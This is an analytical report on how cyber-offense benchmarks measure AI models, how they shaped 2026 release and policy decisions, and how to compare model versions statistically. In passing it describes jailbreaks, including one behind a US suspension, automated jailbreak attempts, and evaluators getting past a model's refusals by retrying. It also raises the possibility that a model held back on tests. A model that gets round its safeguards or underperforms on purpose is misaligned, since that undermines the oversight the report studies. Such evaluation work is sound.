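| Vidoc Security | Files split up by a workflow | Found by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Found by Opus 4.6 only |
| Semgrep | A whole file and a simple instruction | Found by none of 5 models | Found by none of 5 |

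The score of eight out of eight is weak evidence of skill, because a model that called all code vulnerable would also pass. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six of the models both the original FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired version. In a large program, that many false alarms would make the real vulnerability hard to pick out. The error rate may be lower on ordinary code, since repaired code closely resembles the vulnerable version.

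GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, made no mistakes in that comparison and was also the one that explained the OpenBSD flaw, but it failed a basic exercise in recognising safe code. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work and that the system around the model matters more.

Fort's results suggest that Mythos Preview adds little for an expert who can already narrow the search to the right code and weed out false alarms, at least for flaws as simple as the FreeBSD one. Semgrep's results suggest that the alternatives to Mythos Preview are much worse for someone who can only ask a model to find a vulnerability. A model that succeeds with such a vague request could therefore give more uplift to novices than to experts.

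However, neither company ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions as the older models. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, while Semgrep tested each model eight times. An older model with a 1% chance of finding the flaw in each run would miss it in all eight tests about 92% of the time, but would almost certainly find it at least once in a thousand runs. Semgrep's experiment therefore can't rule out that older models would have found the flaw if given as many runs as Anthropic used.

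Software can also do some of the narrowing that AISLE first did by hand. In AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, an automated pipeline searched entire codebases and found the FreeBSD flaw again with very small models. *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside attempt by clearbluejar to repeat this, had a less clear result. It ran the pipeline on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the flaw. If such pipelines become reliable and easy to use, novices will have a better alternative too, and the uplift from a restricted model will shrink.

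For some types of vulnerability, better alternatives to Mythos may already exist. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested whether models notice when an application fails to check that a user is allowed to open a record. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. Mythos's exact rank means little because Semgrep graded it differently from the others and ran it inside a product built to look for many kinds of flaw.

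These experiments are about finding vulnerabilities. AISLE asked models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw but didn't have them build anything, and Fort accepts that Mythos-class models may be distinctly better at building exploits. Mythos Preview had its widest lead on the exploit benchmarks, which supports this view. It therefore probably helps attackers more with building exploits than with finding vulnerabilities.

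Discovery is also harder to judge because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms the model raises before anyone filters its output. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the showcased findings are typical, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues.

### Between a test score and a successful attack

Many tests, including Zero Energy, largely skip the first step of an attack, which is getting into the target's systems. A model can help with that step by writing phishing emails. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on traditional ones. A model that writes better phishing emails could therefore help attackers considerably without scoring higher on an exploit benchmark.

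Once inside, the attacker may face people who notice and respond. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders but warn that such tests will be more complex and expensive. The results will also depend on the defenders' skill, so a fair comparison of two models would require defenders of equal skill.

Safeguards slow attackers down more than they stop them. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. Lawfare describes a report about a single hacker who used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. Neither model was the best available by the time the report came out. The case shows that an attacker can succeed without the highest-scoring model, but it doesn't show how many of those companies the hacker could have breached without AI.

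Anyone able to adapt an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's NCSC, expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a new closed model can limit how much it helps attackers, but only for the months it takes open models to catch up.

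The cost of an attack protects many organisations that are not well defended. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert intruders mainly because such experts are scarce and have more valuable targets. If an agent can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, that protection weakens.

Whether a faster exploit does any damage depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Suppose a company takes ten days to install a fix after a vulnerability becomes public, and attackers need five days to build an exploit. The company is exposed for five days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for nine. A company that installs the fix within 12 hours isn't exposed in either case. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* reported that the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk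 to days and predicted that it would shrink further. Haigh now tells organisations to install fixes within hours.

### Do tests overstate or understate the risk?

Tests may overstate the risk because their targets are easy. Exploit benchmarks usually supply the vulnerability, whereas real attackers don't know whether a target has a usable flaw. Ranges have no security team, and evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards. Haigh himself warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

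Tests may also understate the risk. A patient attacker can use more tokens than evaluators do, and models succeed more often with larger token budgets, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also found. Attackers can choose their targets too. A model that succeeds against only 1% of companies looks weak on a benchmark, but an attacker who uses it against a thousand companies would expect to get into ten.

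These arguments mostly apply to different victims. A high score on an undefended range probably overstates the danger to an organisation that installs fixes quickly and watches its network closely, but the simulated targets may be harder to attack than the real network of an organisation with old software and nobody watching. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

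Opinions also differ about which attackers gain most. RAND's trial is weak evidence that novices do, while CSIS argues that moderately skilled attackers do, which would make sense if they know enough to direct a model and check its work but lack some of the skills it supplies. The NCSC expected novices to benefit "from a low base", but it thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled attackers to remain involved. Zero Energy has since cast doubt on that forecast, at least for simulated networks without defenders. As models become able to carry out more of an attack alone, their users' skill matters less, and a benchmark score for autonomous work comes closer to measuring what a novice could achieve with the model.

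## How have benchmark results shaped release decisions and government policy?

Developers and governments can't wait until researchers know exactly how much a model helps attackers. In 2026 they withheld, released and suspended models and rewrote security advice, often because of a test result. The table lists the main decisions and shows whether another reasonable choice of tests could have changed them.

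| Decision | Evidence behind it | Could other tests have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Its own zero-day searches and exploit tests | Yes |
| The US suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Reportedly a single jailbreak; no published benchmark | Probably |
| The US sets a threshold for "covered frontier models" (August) | A classified benchmark | Outsiders can't tell |
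| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical (September) | Internal tests and expert assessments | Possibly |
| Amazon judges Nova 2.0 Lite safe to release | Cybench and practice networks | Very unlikely |
| Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk "Limited" | 50 private challenges | Unlikely, given its definition of "Limited" |
| Britain's NCSC tells organisations to review their defences (December) | Zero Energy | No |

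### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

No written rule required Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies in which developers state which abilities would trigger extra precautions. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described worrying cyber abilities, such as discovering new chains of exploits, but did not set an exact threshold. The February 2026 version dropped the category. When Anthropic decided how to release Mythos Preview two months later, it therefore had to rely on its own judgement, which it based on tests in which Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6.

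Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on CyberGym, on AISI's expert CTF tasks and in the first runs of The Last Ones, so those three tests alone would have supported similar releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with additional safeguards and a programme that gives trusted users fuller access. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench supports Anthropic's greater caution, but that benchmark came out after Anthropic's decision.

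Anterola and colleagues present these two releases as a case for formal thresholds. OpenAI had a threshold, and crossing it had documented consequences. Anthropic had no threshold to apply but imposed stricter limits. The advantage of a threshold is that outsiders can hold a developer to it. Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any commitment on cyber risk.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

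OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck on how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

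Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it helps attackers enough to add expected damage "at severe scale". The same ability could count as High at OpenAI and still fall below this threshold.

None of these definitions specifies a test or a score, so each developer has to decide which results count. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at High rather than Critical even though the model had saturated the company's capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks.

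On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days but named no test. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every agentic use of the model, including training. By the release in September, OpenAI had replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite designation.

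Whether Astra meets the definition depends on which results count. Its exploits for a browser, a kernel and ten Sandbox Bench targets fit the first part, if a dozen targets amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and on that evidence alone OpenAI could have defended a rating of High. Zero Energy fits the second part of the definition better than Irregular's tests do, but nobody was defending the network, and AISI published the result three months after the designation.

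The standard of proof may matter more than the choice of tests. If a developer takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability, one alarming result is enough, even when other results are reassuring. If it waits for proof, a single reassuring result can delay the precautions. OpenAI used the first standard in August, so more modest results from Irregular would probably not have changed what it did that month.

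### Why failing an easy test is informative

The best models have saturated many CTF puzzles, but some developers still use them, with some justification, to argue that a model adds little risk.

A real attack requires the skills that easy puzzles test, along with many others. A model that can't solve the puzzles therefore probably can't carry out the attack, but one that solves them may or may not be able to. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless.

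| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |
| Easy, with a poor scaffold | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |

Failing the easy test almost rules out that a model is dangerous, but passing it gives little information. On the hard test, a pass is the more informative result. As the last row shows, failing the easy test is no longer reassuring if a poor scaffold, a small budget or refusals make many dangerous models fail it.

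Amazon's argument mostly holds despite this problem. Its threshold is a model that lets a non-expert find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities beyond what public tools allow. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 7.5% over Nova 1.0 Pro on Cybench. If that means percentage points, the gain is three of the 40 tasks. Most of it came from challenges rated easy or very easy, and some successes needed human guidance.

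The researchers also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on practice networks from Hack The Box. The model first worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally alongside a person. They found a marginal benefit only in cloud security and concluded that the model was below Amazon's threshold.

ExploitBench or a cyber range would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion, because a model that gains mostly on the easiest puzzles is very unlikely to build browser exploits. However, Krishna and colleagues describe some of the model's failures as responsible behaviour, such as not pursuing aggressive exploitation when it met a security barrier. If the model was holding back, those failures are weak evidence of what it could do without its safety training.

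The problem is more serious for Beam, an open-weight model from the AI developer Reflection. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection based its cyber rating on 50 private challenges from Irregular, of which 40 test single skills and the other ten make up CyScenarioBench. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the one expert challenge. Reflection accepts that success at such challenges is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real danger.

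Reflection used its own scaffold, which it had not tuned for security work, and acknowledges that a stronger one could raise the score substantially. It argues that the drop between medium and hard challenges is too large for a better scaffold to change its conclusion. But Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models tested, while most of the others did better than Beam on the easy ones. This pattern looks more like unreliability than a missing skill. A better scaffold can sometimes make a model more reliable, and anyone who downloads Beam can try to build one.

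The rating also depends on Reflection's definition of "Limited", which covers models that do not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model just as dangerous as the most dangerous open model would qualify. Beam trailed the leading open models on Irregular's challenges, so most other tests would probably have produced the same rating.

### Washington's classified benchmark

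President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that made a cyber benchmark part of federal policy. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test and decide what makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. It asks companies to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, while an earlier draft asked for 90. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

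The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Academic researchers and smaller companies will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy, that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect.

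The framework was roughly on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised it.

Outsiders also can't check whether the benchmark has saturated, and one designed in mid-2026 may not stay useful for long. ExploitBench was new in May, and Astra scored 100% on it in September. A threshold based on network attacks would cover more models than one based on complete browser exploits. Because the framework is voluntary, a badly chosen test would affect which models the government sees early but wouldn't stop any release.

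Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* identifies a 10 June directive from CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, as the most enforceable measure to follow the order. The directive does not depend on the benchmark. It tells civilian agencies not to rely mainly on fixed severity scores when they deal with vulnerabilities, because AI has sped up both discovery and exploitation.

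### The suspension of Fable 5

In the same month, the government effectively took two models off the market on much thinner public evidence. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

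No published benchmark result explains the decision, and neither of the following accounts comes from the government. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) relays Anthropic's understanding that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Woodward and Rogoyski instead link the directive to the ability, which Anthropic had claimed for Mythos Preview, to find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

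If Anthropic's account is right, a simple comparison could have changed the decision. Researchers could have given other public models the same codebase, without a jailbreak, and counted how many of the flaws those models found. If the models had found all of them, the jailbreak would have given attackers nothing new. So far, the claim that other models can find these flaws comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its own models back on sale.

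The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI's researchers tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". It attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. The government therefore restored access based on a test of the safeguards, without requiring evidence that the models were less capable than it had feared.

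Anthropic has since proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Riegler and colleagues list its four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of work it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expert help. The June jailbreak would score zero if Anthropic has described it correctly. Axios names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's partners in developing a shared standard.

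Evaluators have good reason to measure the effect of a jailbreak, not just whether it worked. Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated jailbreak attempts on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, with tasks that included phishing and hacking. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9%, and the researcher confirmed 45.8%. The exact rates depend on one reader's judgement, although three automated graders ranked the models in the same order. By the judge's count alone, Claude would have looked about two-thirds as easy to misuse as GPT-4o.

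### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC's advice depends less on the test behind it than the other decisions do. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to reduce what they expose to the internet, watch continuously for intruders, rehearse their response to an attack, and replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor.

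Zero Energy's misconfigured router and lack of human defenders weaken the claim that AI can break into a well-defended company. Those flaws hardly affect this advice, because the measures it recommends also protect against human attackers. An organisation that followed it would lose little if AISI's result exaggerated the danger.

In March, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network for about £65, although none could finish it. That weaker result was already reason enough to patch and monitor systems, and Zero Energy made the advice more urgent.

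### How much time does restricting a model buy?

When a developer restricts a model's release, defenders have until open models catch up to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts this time at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Both figures come from GLM-5.2, which trailed closed models by four months on 70 narrow, CTF-style tasks and by seven months on a cyber range called The Last Ones. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. Results on the two kinds of test differed even more for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. It matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed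 models for cyber work.

The seven-month figure also depends on which closed developer is used for comparison. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which averaged 11 of the 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, also averaged about 11 steps, according to Anterola and colleagues. On this range, GLM-5.2 was therefore seven months behind Anthropic but about four months behind OpenAI.

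If these gaps stay the same, they imply the following dates for open models of similar ability.

| Assumed gap | Basis | Open model equal to Mythos Preview | Open model equal to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks | August 2026 | January 2027 |
| 7 months | GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones | November 2026 | April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI's tests of open models from 2025 | October 2026 to February 2027 | March to July 2027 |

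These dates assume that open models will repeat the jumps of April and September. AISI warns that it can't predict from its July results whether open models will repeat the April jump.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

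TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score 32% without completing a single exploit. Kimi K3's 32% means it showed about five of the benchmark's 16 capabilities on an average vulnerability. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading American models reached 28.5 steps and that the strongest completed six or seven runs in ten.

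Kimi K3's distance behind the closed models depends on which of these results one uses.

| Measure | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Closed model with a similar or better result | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 | Opus 4.6, February: 16 | About 5 months |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 | At least 3 months |
| Average ExploitBench score | 32% | GPT-5.5, April: 34% | About 3 months |
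| ExploitBench vulnerabilities on which it ran its own code | 0 of 41 | Mythos Preview, April: 18 of 41 | More than 3 months, with no known upper limit |

The table suggests that restricting a model delays attacks on poorly defended company networks by perhaps three to five months. The delay is longer for complete browser exploits, but Kimi K3's score of zero does not show how much longer.

These gaps are rough estimates. The comparison of average ExploitBench scores combines results from different testers. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate between 0.3% and 45%. CAISI calls its results preliminary, and the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run. The institutes also tested the American models without system-level safeguards.

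Results from a second evaluator also vary by test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 on a suite of long attacks, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. But Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, which uses real products. A government could therefore conclude that open models were catching up quickly or that they were still far behind, depending on which test it looked at.

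Restricting a model keeps its abilities from the public for less time if a competitor releases a similar one. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it did about as well as the early Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones. For that kind of attack, Anthropic's restriction delayed public access to comparable ability by about two weeks, except where OpenAI's safeguards blocked it.

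When open models catch up, attackers may also pay less. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### A common threshold on The Last Ones

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete The Last Ones even once, with 100 million tokens and a fixed scaffold. No model from before 2026 had done so. The researchers think a line between "never" and "sometimes" is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5%. Higher thresholds would cover models that find vulnerabilities on their own or break into hardened targets.

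To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the researchers also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This doesn't work because, with the Clopper–Pearson method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model has completed at least one run. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50 runs.

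Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a positive value would solve the problem, though people could again dispute the choice of value. With a minimum of 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs to trigger the safeguards. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would trigger them, but Kimi K3 would not. The result for GPT-5.5 would depend on the source, because published counts range from one to three successes.

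The researchers also estimate the harm that the safeguards would have to prevent. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = number of attacks per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

and then subtract the harm expected without AI. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of damage a year. To keep the figure below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The inputs are mostly the researchers' own assumptions, and the estimate gives no credit for AI's help to defenders. They say that the threshold would stand even if these figures changed.

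The main objection is that one cyber range is a narrow basis for a rule. Developers could train models to do well on similar networks. The range has no active defenders, and it doesn't test whether models can build browser exploits, the skill in which they differ most. Leading new models also complete the range regularly, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

The researchers' best reply is that they are proposing a minimum, and each developer can set a stricter threshold. A shared test that outsiders can run is better than private tests that nobody can compare. This defends the lowest threshold well but is less convincing for the higher ones. One of those uses CyberGym, which the researchers describe in July 2026 as unsaturated, with a top score of about 20%, although Anthropic had reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April. A rule that names a test therefore needs someone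 to keep the test up to date.

A threshold shared by several companies also needs somebody to enforce it. According to Anterola and colleagues, no existing body can do this. California's law on advanced AI, for example, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own policy.

### Does restricting the model miss the system around it?

Riegler and colleagues argue that rules that cover only models miss much of the danger, because the scaffold contributes so much. They gave a tiny open model with 1.2 billion parameters a program containing nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine when it ran inside a pipeline that matched suspicious code patterns, drew on a hand-made collection of exploits and checked for crashes. Without those components, it caused none of the crashes and named the right line of code for two of the weaknesses.

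The researchers therefore want whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do to have the duty to assess it. In their experiment, that is whoever built the scaffold. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and the researchers argue that someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model doesn't clearly fit any of these roles.

The experiment shows that a model's score can reflect work that other software did. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds make small models dangerous, because the weaknesses were planted and the researchers built the exploit collection by hand, so they may have supplied much of the skill. Another system they cite, AgentFlow, is better evidence for that claim. It automatically redesigned the scaffold around a much larger open model and found ten zero-days in a real browser, two of them critical sandbox escapes,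 using 192 graphics processors for seven days.

There are still two good reasons to keep rules focused on models. First, scaffolds have not closed the gap between models on the hardest tests. Even with OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 stayed far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Second, only a few companies train the best models, while anyone can write a scaffold, and criminals would ignore a requirement to assess theirs.

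Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models is necessary but argue that it isn't sufficient. A rule for models could meet part of their objection by requiring developers to test each model with the best scaffold available and retest it when a better one appears. If the new result is alarming, the developer of a closed model can tighten access, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people, because it can't take back downloaded copies.

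## How should tests be chosen to compare two versions?

A useful comparison starts with a narrower claim than "version 2 is better at hacking than version 1", and evaluators then choose tests that check it. A developer planning a release, a government setting a threshold and a company worried about its own network need to know different things about a new model, and the broad claim is too vague to guide any of them.

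Government guidance recommends the same approach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark, then record whether the benchmark measures it directly, is only related to it, or predicts some real-world outcome. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The table applies this guidance to four common claims.

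| Claim about the new version | Tests that bear on it | Tests that don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It is better at finding new vulnerabilities | FrontierCyber; CyberGym at level 0; searches of the same real software by both versions on the same budget | CyberGym at level 1, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which all tell the model about the vulnerability |
| It is better at building exploits | ExploitBench; ExploitGym with defences on | CyberGym, where a crash is enough |
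| It is better at attacking a network | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, Zero Energy, CyScenarioBench | CTF puzzles; exploit benchmarks |
| It helps a novice more | A randomised trial in which one group has the old version and the other has the new one | Any test in which the model works alone |

The middle column omits question-and-answer tests of security knowledge because they support none of these claims. For example, Krishna and colleagues report that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85% on two such tests, CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, yet its gains on Cybench came mostly from the easiest puzzles. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warns that these tests may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills.

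Trials with novices are slow and expensive, so developers use substitutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, calls an Irregular benchmark a "meaningful proxy" for uplift because the model must complete difficult tasks alone. This claim is plausible but needs evidence. Researchers could run trials with several models and check whether novices do better with the ones that score higher on the benchmark.

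### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both versions should score well above zero and well below the maximum on the test. When a test is too hard, partial credit can help, even on real systems with no answer key. Irregular gives partial credit in FrontierCyber by planting evidence. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes a phone with an unusually named app that the browser should not be able to see. If the app's name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never finishes the attack.

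Keeping only the tasks that the old version failed makes a test harder, but it also favours the new version. Suppose two equally good versions each have a 50% chance of solving every task. If an evaluator runs the old version once and keeps only the tasks it failed, its recorded score on those tasks is 0%, while the new version will score about 50%. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can select tasks with a third model or run the old version again on the remaining tasks.

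The tasks should also be newer than the later of the two models' training cutoffs. Even new tasks offer little protection if the model can look up the answers during the test. The International Network therefore recommends turning off internet access unless the task needs it.

Both versions need the same protocol, except that the prompts and scaffold may reasonably differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. The scoring should always be identical. The safest approach is to run both versions in one common scaffold and then each in its best one. If the new version scores higher only in its own scaffold, evaluators should report that.

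Finding the best scaffold takes trial and error, which evaluators shouldn't do on the tasks that produce the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks for tuning and saving 20–30% for the final test. On ExploitBench, that would leave only 8 to 12 of the 41 vulnerabilities. It would be better to tune on other V8 vulnerabilities and keep all 41 for the comparison.

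Evaluators should fix the tests and the analysis before they see any results. If an evaluator compares two equally good models on 12 independent tests, there is a 46% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Reporting only that test would be misleading. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison made, including any the evaluator might prefer to leave out. With Holm's method, one of the two it offers, the smallest of 12 p-values must be below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, to count as significant. The International Network considers it best practice to approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluator gets the model.

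Results at equal cost should appear alongside the main scores. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with the old version and succeeds 20% of the time, while an attempt with the new version costs $40 and succeeds 50% of the time. For $40, the old version gets four attempts and has a 59% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The old version is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can fail without being noticed. If the first failure would alert the target, the new version is better because its first attempt has a 50% chance of success, compared with 20% for the old version.

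Finally, the conclusion should still hold if any one test is removed. For example, Mythos Preview outscores GPT-5.5 on exploit building, 18 to 0 on ExploitBench and 157 to 120 on ExploitGym. Removing either test leaves it ahead, so the claim that it builds exploits better is fairly safe, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on which test remains.

The official guidance covers these conditions only in part. The International Network's document excludes the interpretation of results and tests of agents, although the Network says many of its practices apply to agent tests. Most cyber benchmarks test agents. A draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in January 2026 covers more. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft includes agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

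### How many runs are enough?

On The Last Ones, AISI's newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. By Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in 20 runs, two equally good models would differ by at least this much 37% of the time (p = 0.37), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 18% given earlier in the report counted only differences in Mythos Preview's favour. Against a score of 3 out of 10, a model would need at least 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

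Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate how many attempts it needs. If the two models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts per model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference.

| True success rates | What the difference represents | Attempts needed per model |
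|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | The completion rates on The Last Ones | About 40 |
| 50% and 66.7% | Odds doubled, in the middle of the scale | About 130 |
| 95% and 97.4% | Odds doubled, near the maximum | About 960 |
| 2% and 3.9% | Odds doubled, near zero | About 1,200 |
| 68.6% and 71.4% | AISI's expert CTF scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | About 4,200 |

The three middle rows show that a badly matched test needs many more attempts. Detecting the same improvement takes seven to nine times as many near either end of the scale as in the middle.

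Forty runs are affordable on many ranges. They would cost $3,400 at AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt with Opus 4.6. Fisher's test is more conservative than the formula and would require nearly 50 runs. With ten runs per model, the formula gives a less than 30% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. A non-significant result from ten runs per model is therefore not evidence that the two models are equal.

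Partial credit can reduce the number of runs. For scores such as the average number of steps completed, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the approximation

n = 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference)²

If the number of steps a model completes on a cyber range has a standard deviation of six between runs, detecting an average difference of six steps between two models takes 16 runs per model.

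### Why repeated runs are not independent

The figure of 4,200 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. AISI's published percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 expert tasks, so 4,200 attempts would mean 200 per task. Most of those would add little information, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again.

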